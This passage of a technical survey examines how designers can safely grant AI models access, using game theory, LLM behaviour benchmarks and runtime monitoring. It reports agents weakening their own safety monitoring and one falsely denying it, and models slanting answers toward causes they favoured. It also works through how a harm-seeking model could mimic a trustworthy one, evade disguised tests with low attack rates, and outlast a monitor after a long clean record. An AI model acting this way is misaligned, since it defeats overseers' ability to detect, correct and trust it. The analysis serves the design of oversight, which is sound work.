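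*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) tests models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2 on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The benchmark scores rationality in the one-round version by how often a model defects. This measure is valid only if the model's objective is to maximize its own points. A model whose objective also included the other player's points would score badly for pursuing that objective correctly.

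### Finding the best move for an assigned payoff

The best evidence on this comes from games that no model can have memorized. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates two-player card games with betting, hidden cards and unfamiliar rules. Twelve models, instructed to maximize their expected chips, played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games. An exact equilibrium could be computed for 27 of the games, and ten models played 1,080 matches against equilibrium play. The five frontier models roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88.

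Shadarevian and colleagues also scored 66,306 individual decisions by their regret, the amount by which a move falls short of the best reply to the equilibrium strategy. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. For the frontier models as a group, the share of decisions with zero regret fell from 98% in the easiest third of the games to 93% in the hardest third, where the researchers could score only two of the 16 games.

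These figures give an upper bound on how often a model makes a *strictly* dominated move, one that does worse than some alternative against every opponent. Such a move always has positive regret, so GPT-6 Astra made one in at most 0.9% of the scored decisions. The assume-admissible rule also excludes moves that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better. Those moves can have zero regret against a particular opponent, so the experiment gives no upper bound on how often a model makes them.

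*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tests dominance more directly, but with weaker models. It uses all 144 one-shot games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Four open-weight models chose the action that dominance or equilibrium prescribes in 71% to 89% of cases. Every model did best when both players had a dominant action, and worse when the right choice depended on predicting the other player.

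A simple classifier could read from a model's internal activations which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but it could not do the same for the opponent's payoffs. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 chose almost identically, but only the tuned version's internal signal helped predict its choices once the payoffs were accounted for. Two models can therefore pass the same behavioural test for different reasons, which makes it harder to predict what either would do outside the test.

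The games in both studies end after one decision or one deal. In the delegation game, a worker that causes harm bears the consequences over an infinite future. A designer who relies on the assume-admissible rule is therefore extrapolating from short games to an endless one, and from chips to whatever objective the model actually has.

### Responding to a known opponent

*GENSTRAT* also tested how well models respond to a strategy they know in advance, as rational synthesis requires. Three models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 games, and the game engine ran them as opponents. Some players received a description of the opposing program along with the rules, and others played without one. Over 520 pairs of deals, players with the description averaged 0.72 more chips per game.

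For five of the games, the researchers could compute the best and worst possible replies to each program. They scored the players from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Player | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models played essentially the best reply once they could read the opponent's strategy. So a frontier model that has read a controller's code could probably respond to it very well, at least if the controller is about as simple as these programs.

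Zhang and Sarkar (2026) study opponents with limited foresight in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. A level-0 player ignores its opponent, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. In one of their games, each player requests a number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount. Requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and requesting exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player requests 70, so a level-1 player requests 68 and a level-2 player requests 66.

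Four models played four such games against opponents from level 0 to level 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro found the exact best reply in 71% to 92.5% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 41% to 54%. It calculated each step correctly but usually stopped one step too early against higher-level opponents.

A near miss of this kind can earn less than ignoring the opponent. A level-5 opponent requests 60, and the best reply, 58, earns 82. A player who stops one step early also requests 60 and earns only 60. A player who ignored the opponent and requested 70 would have earned 70.

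Inferring the opponent's strategy is harder. Zhang and Sarkar replaced the description with 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained some random variation. Accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 90.5% in the number-request game, where Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had with the description. But accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction and to 2.5% or less in a bargaining game. The models identified the right reply more often when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected them to do.

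Earlier models had similar trouble. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against bots with fixed rules for reacting to wins and losses. Against one bot, humans finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead, while the models finished 6.4 behind.

The premise is therefore better supported if the operators publish the controller's strategy than if the model must infer it from a log. *GENSTRAT* does not test learning over time, because its players keep no memory between deals.

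### Cooperating when it pays

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest study of cooperation, covering 25 models and 38 games. Its stated total is 51,906 trials, but the counts for its two experimental designs add up to about 57,900. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Whether cooperation is the better choice depends on the partner. In Affonso's basic prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players know the game lasts ten rounds. If the partner plays tit for tat, always cooperating earns 30 points, always defecting earns 14, and cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32.

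Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour was closest to the best of these plans. Averaged over its opponents, it cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, and so gave up most of what a cooperative partner would have offered. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated at first and still did so in 57% of final rounds.

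If points are the payoff, cooperating in the final round is a dominated move. Claude Opus 4.6 may have cooperated because it did not work this out, or because it was pursuing a goal other than points. Affonso leans towards the second explanation because the model's reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round, but concedes that the model may not reason backwards from the end. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the prompts gave only the rules, the history and a question, and Affonso did not run the planned variants with different goals at scale. In *GENSTRAT*, by contrast, the instructions told the models what to maximize.

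For a controller that withdraws access after misconduct, how a model reacts to its partner matters more than its average cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly reacted, with rates of 2.1% and 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a threat to withdraw cooperation would be a poor incentive for it.

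These dispositions change between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. A designer who relies on such a disposition has to measure it again after every upgrade. The estimates for individual frontier models are also imprecise, because Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of frontier model, game and opponent.

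*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also found extreme behaviour. People cooperate in about 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma decisions, but every model tested either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. Not all models are this extreme, since GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of cases in Affonso's study. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, people typically contribute less over time. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less.

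Longer histories can also change behaviour. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that letting models recall more of the history weakened their intent to cooperate in repeated games. In one of these games, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which then grows by half and is shared equally. Each contributed point returns only half a point to its owner, so keeping it is always better in a single round. But if all three contribute, each ends the round with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if they all keep their points. A controller that runs indefinitely produces a long history, which might shift a model's behaviour in such a game.

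*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that even the language of the prompt affected how models of the GPT-4o generation behaved, with the most unconditional defection in Arabic and the most cooperation in French.

Copies of one model present a different problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. Ferraz and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents cooperated with similar counterparts in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When these agents considered a move, they changed their prediction of what their counterpart would do. Dominance reasoning does not allow for this, because it compares a player's moves while holding the other player's strategy fixed. If a designer uses one copy to do the work and another to review it, the rules that treat the copies as separate players may therefore predict their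 behaviour badly.

### Does the model keep an objective, and is it the model's own?

A designer might try to create a worker by writing its objective into the system prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a simulated investment fund, using eight models, all now superseded, with ten runs per experiment. The system prompt told each model to maximize profit, while messages during the run urged it to reduce emissions instead. All except GPT-4o-mini kept to the assigned goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

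The same models were less reliable when they took over a run that another model had started. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift from the goal for 30 steps and then had another model continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, even though the system prompt still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments of this kind. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal.

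OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. But behavior over thirty steps is weak evidence that a model will keep pursuing an objective such as GF d2, which requires d2 to hold infinitely often.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested what 20 language models prefer when nobody has assigned them a goal, by having them choose between tasks and then start or complete the one they chose. A typical model picked its favourite kind of question over its least favourite about 97% of the time. Nearly all preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they produced when free to write anything. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious than when it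 was creative.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers train models to help with dull work. None of the three models in the delegation game has an objective that reflects such preferences. A model that dislikes tedium is not indifferent and may have a reason to idle, which a designer who assumed GF d2 would miss.

More capable models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no fixed ranking can produce. This trend was clear for general questions, but for occupational tasks it was no longer significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt.

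However, a consistent ranking does not necessarily motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

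Models did not write better for outcomes they ranked highly, as they should have if the rankings acted as incentives. In 8,400 comparisons, judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred entries written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. Models did write worse when success would fund a harmful cause, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached.

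*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) found that models' values do influence some kinds of work. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure down to 36 million, while repeatedly saying that its estimate was honest. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer if they favoured the recipient.

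The two studies are compatible. Zhou and Ackerman's models could promote an outcome they preferred only by producing better work, whereas Betley and colleagues' models could often do so by slanting an answer that was hard to check. The studies also tested different models, and Zhou and Ackerman included small ones such as Qwen3.5 9B. Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models pursue these values in all contexts.

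Language models' preferences seem to depend heavily on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models to compare countries, varying the wording of the questions and the deployment context. Rewording produced a significant change in 10% of its tests on individual decisions, and changing the deployment context did so in 37%. Preferences are therefore fairly robust to paraphrase, but a ranking measured in a questionnaire may not hold when the same model works as a coding agent.

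*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a transfer. It fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final rounds of games, where no later moves complicate the decision. The predictions were wrong most consistently about the models' own monetary payoff. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also finds that models fall short of maximizing expected utility, the standard definition of rational choice under uncertainty. Models often recognize tests and can behave differently in them, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may have influenced their results.

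Current models have preferences, but the evidence does not support assuming that a model has a fixed objective and that everything it does is a means to that objective. The evidence also cannot distinguish a worker from a harm-seeker, because no experiment here gives a model a realistic chance to do the harm that would set them apart.

### Moves outside the graph

Laboratory games cannot test whether a language model stays within the moves the environment model allows, because the software enforces the rules. In a real deployment, an unexpected action takes effect. *GENSTRAT*, for example, gives players a menu of legal actions and plays a random legal action if it cannot interpret a reply, which happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

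In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases of this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents working on the company's tasks took routine instructions as permission to weaken its internal safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agents were doing routine coding work at the time.

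In the delegation game, this would be a move from m1 or m2 to a state in which the filter no longer reports reliably. The graph has no such state. A designer who thought of the monitor as part of the controller would have had no reason to add one, since the model was not supposed to be able to change the monitor. Because of the false denial, an operator who asks the model what it did could also record the move as ordinary work.

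Two cases don't show how often this happens, but a guarantee that covers every strategy on the graph fails if it happens once. OpenAI had already reported that an earlier model tended to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. The company turned observed failures into tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. A designer can similarly add an edge to the graph for every incident, but this covers only moves that someone has already noticed.

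## What a misaligned model could gain from each assumption

No experiment so far can distinguish a worker from a harm-seeker, so a designer who assumes the model is a worker may be wrong. The damage from that mistake depends on the rule. In the table, the designer has assumed a worker, the model is a harm-seeker, and the controller is one the rule accepts for the delegation game.

| Rule | Controller | What is lost, and when | Does capability make it worse? |
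|---|---|---|---|
| hostile rule, obliging game for GF d1, safety-first best effort | always restricted access | restricted work, whenever the model idles | only through moves missing from the graph |
| best effort for φ, A′ → φ, rational synthesis, secure equilibria, assume-admissible synthesis for χ | always full access | safety, at the first grant or a later one | hardly, because harm takes one move |
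| rational synthesis that allows for both GF d1 and GF d2 | alternating access | safety, once the model has completed a restricted task | yes, because the model has to earn the grant |

The hostile rule, obliging games and safety-first best effort all guarantee G not-b without assuming anything about the model. Best effort for φ also makes no assumption about the model, but it guarantees nothing in this game.

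The remaining rules give no guarantee when their premise is false, although their proofs stay valid. Once the model chooses b, A′ is false, so A′ → φ is true even if φ is false, and the controller still passes model checking. Assume-admissible synthesis has the same limit. Brenguier and colleagues prove that if any group of players switches to other admissible strategies, the remaining players still meet their objectives, but the theorem covers only strategies that are admissible for the objectives the designer wrote down. Choosing b is dominated for GF d2, so the theorem does not cover a harm-seeker that chooses it.

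The designer may also lose safety after a long record that seemed to confirm the assumption, because a harm-seeker that expects further grants loses nothing by waiting.

A model's capability matters most when its access depends on its conduct. The alternating controller grants full access only after the model finishes a restricted task, so a competent harm-seeker gets it after the first task and one that cannot finish such a task never does. A more capable model is also more likely to avoid dominated moves, as several rules require, which makes a worker safer but a harm-seeker more dangerous.

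### One hostile candidate restores the hostile game

A cautious designer might list several objectives the model could have and look for a controller that achieves φ whichever one it has. This fails if the list includes the objective "φ fails" and no controller can win φ outright. The proof below derives this from determinacy and the definitions of dominance and best response. It is not a published theorem.

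1. Since no controller wins φ, determinacy gives the model a single strategy τ that makes φ fail against every controller.
2. For a model that wants φ to fail, τ is therefore a winning strategy.
3. No other strategy can succeed where τ fails, because τ never fails. So nothing dominates τ, and τ is a best response to every controller.
4. Assume-admissible synthesis and non-cooperative rational synthesis both require the controller to achieve φ against τ, which is impossible.

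The cooperative form of rational synthesis also fails, because a hostile model would gain by abandoning any proposal that achieves φ. A controller that guarantees φ whatever the environment does succeeds against every type of model. So if the designer's list of types includes a hostile one, the problem is exactly the game against a hostile environment.

In the delegation game, adding a harm-seeker to the list has the same effect as adding an indifferent model, because neither assume-admissible synthesis nor non-cooperative rational synthesis can secure φ with either model.

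This hedging can therefore work only across objectives that each give the model a reason to do what φ requires. The alternating controller covers both GF d1 and GF d2, but no controller covers a list that also contains F b. It makes no difference how unlikely the designer thinks the harm-seeker is, because these rules give full weight even to a one-in-a-million type. The designer can fall back on a goal that the controller can guarantee against any environment, here G not-b, or give each type a probability and accept some risk.

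Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study the second option for an AI that advises on medical treatment. The designer doesn't know whether the AI is aligned or hostile, and chooses what patient data to give it. In their example, 40% of patients need a treatment. Treatment is worth 1 to a patient who needs it and −1 to one who doesn't. An extra attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, none of the larger group need treatment, but a hostile AI reports that two-thirds of them do. That is consistent with the known total of 40%, so the designer treats the larger group and the payoff is −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0.

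The designer can limit the damage only by limiting the share of patients the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be mistreated. When the known data already make treatment clearly likely or clearly unlikely to help in every subgroup, the best and worst cases change at a constant rate as the share the AI can influence grows. A designer who uses a weighted average of the two cases then does best to trust the AI fully or not at all, unless the weights make every choice equally good.

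Partial access in the delegation game behaves the same way if it reduces the benefit and the possible harm in equal proportion. A tenth of the credentials then gives a tenth of the expected value, with the same sign. Partial access is a hedge only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. This is compatible with *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which concludes that delegating in a particular context can be rational despite misalignment, but delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment of values. A sandbox is one context where delegation can be rational, since even a harm-seeker may do useful work there.

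### Can the objective be learned from conduct?

To give each type a probability, a designer needs evidence about the model's objective, and the obvious evidence is its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's preferences. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for acting in every state. An observer who knows the whole policy π still has to work out which of the pairs satisfying p(R) = π is the right one.

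For any reward function and any policy π, some planner maps the reward function to π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. So a model that works at every opportunity could be a competent worker, a model with no preferences and a fixed habit, or a model that wants the work to fail and reliably chooses the worst means to that end.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that favouring simple explanations does not exclude the odd ones. They measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R), made up of a planner p and a reward R, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The pair with no preferences and a fixed habit is almost as simple as the policy itself, so it is among the simplest pairs that fit. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which the agent has the opposite reward and acts against it. The second pair needs only two extra negations, so simplicity barely distinguishes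 a set of preferences from its opposite.

They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain detailed information about the agent's biases. This is an informal conjecture and the most disputed part of the argument. If the policy is complex, a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce that policy. The argument might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and there too a degenerate explanation exists, in which the "law" is a list of everything that happens.

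The physics comparison is weaker than it looks, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use any explanation that predicts correctly, while someone who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences has to pick the right pair. The designer of a controller is closer to the physicist. If the designer knew the model's whole strategy, that alone would determine whether the controller succeeds, and the model's objective would be irrelevant.

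After a trial under restricted access, the designer has seen only the part of the model's strategy that covers m1, and needs to know the model's objective to predict how it will act at m2. Explanations that fit its behavior at m1 equally well can predict different behavior at m2, in which case the designer's prediction depends on which explanation they choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or how rationally it acts, and observation cannot supply them. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up post, argues that a simple assumption of this kind can single out even a complicated reward function, since people routinely agree about what others want.

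Rational and assume-admissible synthesis already make such an assumption, since they suppose the model pursues its objective competently. This excludes the perverse saboteur, but it doesn't make a trial informative. At m1, a harm-seeker keeps its chance of reaching b whether it works or idles, so an admissible harm-seeker can do either.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related limit for models that can detect evaluation. If a model's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, a finite set of tests can only narrow the model down to a class of models that behave identically in the tests but may differ elsewhere. The tests can still find failures and measure compliance under the tested conditions. In the delegation game the signal is especially clear, because the model knows which level of access it has.

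### Types that act alike

Economists study this problem with signalling games. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the standard form. Chance picks the sender's type, the sender learns its type and chooses a message, and the receiver sees only the message before acting. In this problem, the sender is the model, the message is its behaviour under restricted access, and the receiver's action is to grant or refuse full access.

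In a *separating* equilibrium, different types send different messages, so the receiver learns the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same message. Because the message is equally likely from every type, updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change the receiver's probabilities.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) applies this to an adviser that may be friendly or hostile. The friendly adviser looks for advice that a hostile one could not or would not give. In one of the paper's games, such advice exists because the hostile adviser would never help the player win the great prize, even to gain trust. In a variant, the hostile adviser can copy anything that would earn trust and then send the player through a trap door in the second round, so no separating equilibrium exists.

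A signal can distinguish harm-seeking language models from others only if it is harder for the harm-seeking ones to send. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which employers offer higher wages to applicants with more education. The offer sorts applicants by ability only if education is sufficiently harder for those with low ability to obtain. Working under restricted access does not meet this condition, because it does not reduce a harm-seeking model's chance of eventually causing harm.

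A harm-seeker that expects a reward for good conduct has good reason to imitate a worker. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses this pattern between people whose motives are uncertain. Reliable service builds trust, and at some point a person can gain by exploiting it. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) shows that even slight uncertainty about a player's payoffs can make it worthwhile to build a reputation early.

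A model can gain more from imitation when the controller adapts to what it learns. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as in rational synthesis. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a leader that infers the follower's payoffs from its responses. The follower can consistently respond as if it had different payoffs, and the leader then uses the strategy intended for a follower with those payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that the follower in these games can compute the best payoffs to fake in polynomial time.

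### A trial period in numbers

Suppose the model has a 1% prior probability of being a harm-seeker and is otherwise a worker that always works. A full-access task has a value of 1 and harm has a value of −1,000. If the controller immediately grants full access for one task, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01. The expected value becomes positive only once the odds of a harm-seeker against a worker fall from their initial 1 to 99 to below 1 to 1,000.

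The designer therefore begins with a trial under restricted access. If a harm-seeker idles in each round independently with probability q, then after n rounds without idling, the odds that the model is a harm-seeker fall to (1 − q)^n to 99. Full access is worthwhile once (1 − q)^n is below 0.099.

| How often a harm-seeker idles | Clean rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 10% of rounds | 22 |
| 1% | 231 |
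| 0.1% | 2,312 |
| never | no number is enough |

The last row is the pooling case, which a strategic harm-seeker would choose because idling gains it nothing and could lose it the grant.

Some harm-seekers may be careless and others disciplined enough never to idle. A trial can eventually exclude the careless ones, but it can't lower the odds of a harm-seeker against a worker below the odds of a disciplined harm-seeker against a worker. With these numbers, a trial can succeed only if fewer than 9.9% of harm-seekers are disciplined. The disciplined share is likely to rise as models become more capable.

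The calculation also assumes that workers never idle. If a worker idles in 5% of rounds and a harm-seeker never does, each clean round is evidence that the model is a harm-seeker. After 22 clean rounds, the odds that it is one have risen from 1:99 to about 1:32.

The threshold of 1 to 1,000 assumes that each grant of access is evaluated separately. If a designer instead plans a series of tasks and counts permanent harm only once, immediate full access can be worthwhile without any trial. With eleven planned tasks, its expected value is at least 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89. This result depends entirely on treating permanent harm as a fixed loss of 1,000, however long the system would otherwise have run.

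*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents and criticizes a similar calculation for a coding assistant. The calculation starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned and supposes that a misaligned one writes vulnerable code 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. But the fixed 1% rate assumes that the assistant doesn't change its behaviour in response to being tested. If it can recognize tests and cares only about deployment, it can behave perfectly in every test, so the tests are no evidence of what it will do once deployed.

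As a remedy, they examine making tests indistinguishable from real use. In the delegation game, the designer would need a sandbox that looks like full access and appears to offer opportunities for harm. In their model, the assistant cannot remember earlier tasks and chooses one rate of defection for both tests and deployment. If it gains only from defecting in deployment and faces 1,000 tests, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it introduces an average of 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses.

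A harm-seeker would choose a lower rate, because it needs to succeed only once. If it attempts harm at a rate of q per task, it will pass all T disguised tests and then do harm in at least one of the D real tasks that follow with probability (1 − q)^T × (1 − (1 − q)^D). The table shows the highest probability it can achieve with 10,000 real tasks, assuming that any attempt during a test is detected and prevents deployment.

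| Disguised tests | Probability that the harm-seeker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 3.5% |

More tests help, but the designer needs many more tests than real tasks. If deployment never ends, the harm-seeker can choose a tiny rate of harm, pass almost any fixed number of tests, and still do harm eventually. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proves in a general model that a designer can screen out misaligned systems or restrain them arbitrarily well by adding tests, if the designer commits to a testing scheme and prevents the AI from knowing whether a task is real. Without such a commitment, testing helps only if the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks.

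Kovařík and colleagues consider a model that occasionally sees a clue that could appear only in deployment. One such clue is enough for the model to infer that it is not being tested. If these clues are common enough, the model's best plan can be to behave well until it sees one. It then passes every test, no matter how many are run.

Raising the stakes gradually may reveal more than a fixed trial. *Starting Small and Commitment*, by Watson, describes efficient equilibria in which partners who are unsure of each other begin with low stakes and increase them over time, and the types separate quickly. A designer could similarly grant full access in stages of increasing scope. A harm-seeker that values any harm equally has a reason to take an early opportunity, since it may not get another, but one that wants only the greatest harm will wait and behave like a worker in the early stages.

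## Monitoring an assumption and falling back

A trial cannot distinguish a worker from a harm-seeker that copies it, but a designer can monitor the model after deployment and stop relying on an assumption once it fails. This helps only if the failure appears in the log early enough for the controller to respond.

### What a finite log can show

When a safety assumption such as G not-b fails, it fails at a definite step. The log up to that step is a *bad prefix*, because no continuation satisfies the assumption. The harm-seeker's objective, F b, has *good prefixes*, after which every continuation satisfies it. A monitor can therefore refute G not-b but can't confirm it while the model can still reach b.

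As long as the play avoids b, no finite prefix settles whether GF d2 holds, because the model may complete tasks forever or never complete another. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) observes that most liveness properties share this problem. F b is an exception, because although it is a liveness property (harm can follow any finite log), a single occurrence of b satisfies it.

The formal definition of *monitorable* requires only that every finite log has some continuation that would settle whether the property holds. *Runtime Verification* (2026) proves that all safety properties meet this condition, as do co-safety properties such as F b. The assumption A′, "G not-b and (GF m2 → GF d2)", also meets it, because the model could always do harm later and so refute A′. But if the model idles at every grant forever, A′ is false and no monitor ever reports it. A reviewer should therefore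 check each part of an assumption separately.

One remedy is to set a deadline. "The model completes a task within any 20 grants of full access" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation at a definite step. However, a model that is merely slow also violates it.

### Rewriting the specification after a violation

Once A fails, a controller synthesized for A → Gua no longer has to satisfy Gua. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) respond by weakening A until it fits the log, and weakening the guarantees only if no controller would otherwise exist.

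In their example, an arbiter gives two devices access to a shared bus, on the assumption that the bus is never locked. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant two at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. In the log, the bus is locked at the first step. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting while locked. Georgescu and colleagues give two repairs that keep every guarantee. One assumes that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, and the other that it is unlocked whenever a device has a grant.

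The second repair is flawed because its assumption is logically equivalent to the rule against granting while locked. Suppose the bus stays locked and a device requests access. If the arbiter grants nothing, the assumption holds and the request goes unanswered. The arbiter can satisfy the implication only by granting while the bus is locked, which breaks both the rule and the assumption. A repaired assumption must therefore be tested, like the original, for whether the controller can void it. The first repair passes this test because the environment can always unlock the bus again, but no finite log can refute its assumption.

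No repair rescues φ after harm in the delegation game. Every assumption consistent with a log that ends in b leaves φ false.

### A strategy for each set of assumptions

Krishna and colleagues use a version of GR(1) that contains only "infinitely often" conditions. To prepare for violations, they compute, for each subset of the assumptions, a gracious strategy that secures as many guarantees as possible if the environment meets only that subset. All these strategies keep the play in the winning region, the set of states from which some gracious strategy satisfies the full specification.

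To build this library, the algorithm goes through the sets of guarantees from largest to smallest and, for each one, through the sets of assumptions from smallest to largest. For each pair it solves an obliging game, in which the controller must enforce those guarantees if those assumptions hold, while keeping it possible for all the original assumptions to hold. At each state it keeps the first strategy it finds for a given set of assumptions, because later ones enforce no more guarantees. Three assumptions and three guarantees require 64 games. The running time is singly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, whereas the direct method takes doubly exponential time.

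During the run, a separate monitor gives each assumption a score between 0 and 1:

1. The score starts at 1, with a decay rate α between 0 and 1.
2. Whenever the environment meets the assumption, the monitor resets the score to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1.
3. At every other step, it multiplies the score by 1 − α.

If the environment stops meeting the assumption, α stays fixed and the score falls towards 0. If the environment keeps meeting it with gaps of at most n steps, the score after k occurrences never drops below (1 − λ^k·α₀)^n, where α₀ is the initial decay rate. This bound tends to 1 as k grows, and the monitor works without being given n. The bound still tends to 1 if the gaps grow, as long as they grow more slowly than exponentially in the number of occurrences.

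After a long good record, this monitor is slow to detect a change. The table uses the settings from the paper's experiments, α₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9.

| Times the model has met the assumption before it stops | Steps until the score falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 269 |
| 100 | about 52,000 |

A model that builds up a record and then stops working would therefore keep a high score for a very long time. A λ closer to 1 reduces this effect, but the scores then take longer to settle when the model works only occasionally.

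The controller turns the scores into probabilities. For each nonempty set of assumptions, it takes the lowest score inside the set and subtracts either the highest score outside it or 1/ln(3 + t), whichever is larger, where t is the current step. The set's weight is (1 + u)/(1 − u), where u is the result of this subtraction. The weight of the empty set comes from another monitor, which checks whether the environment still meets any assumption. At each step the controller picks a library strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

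### Matching pennies

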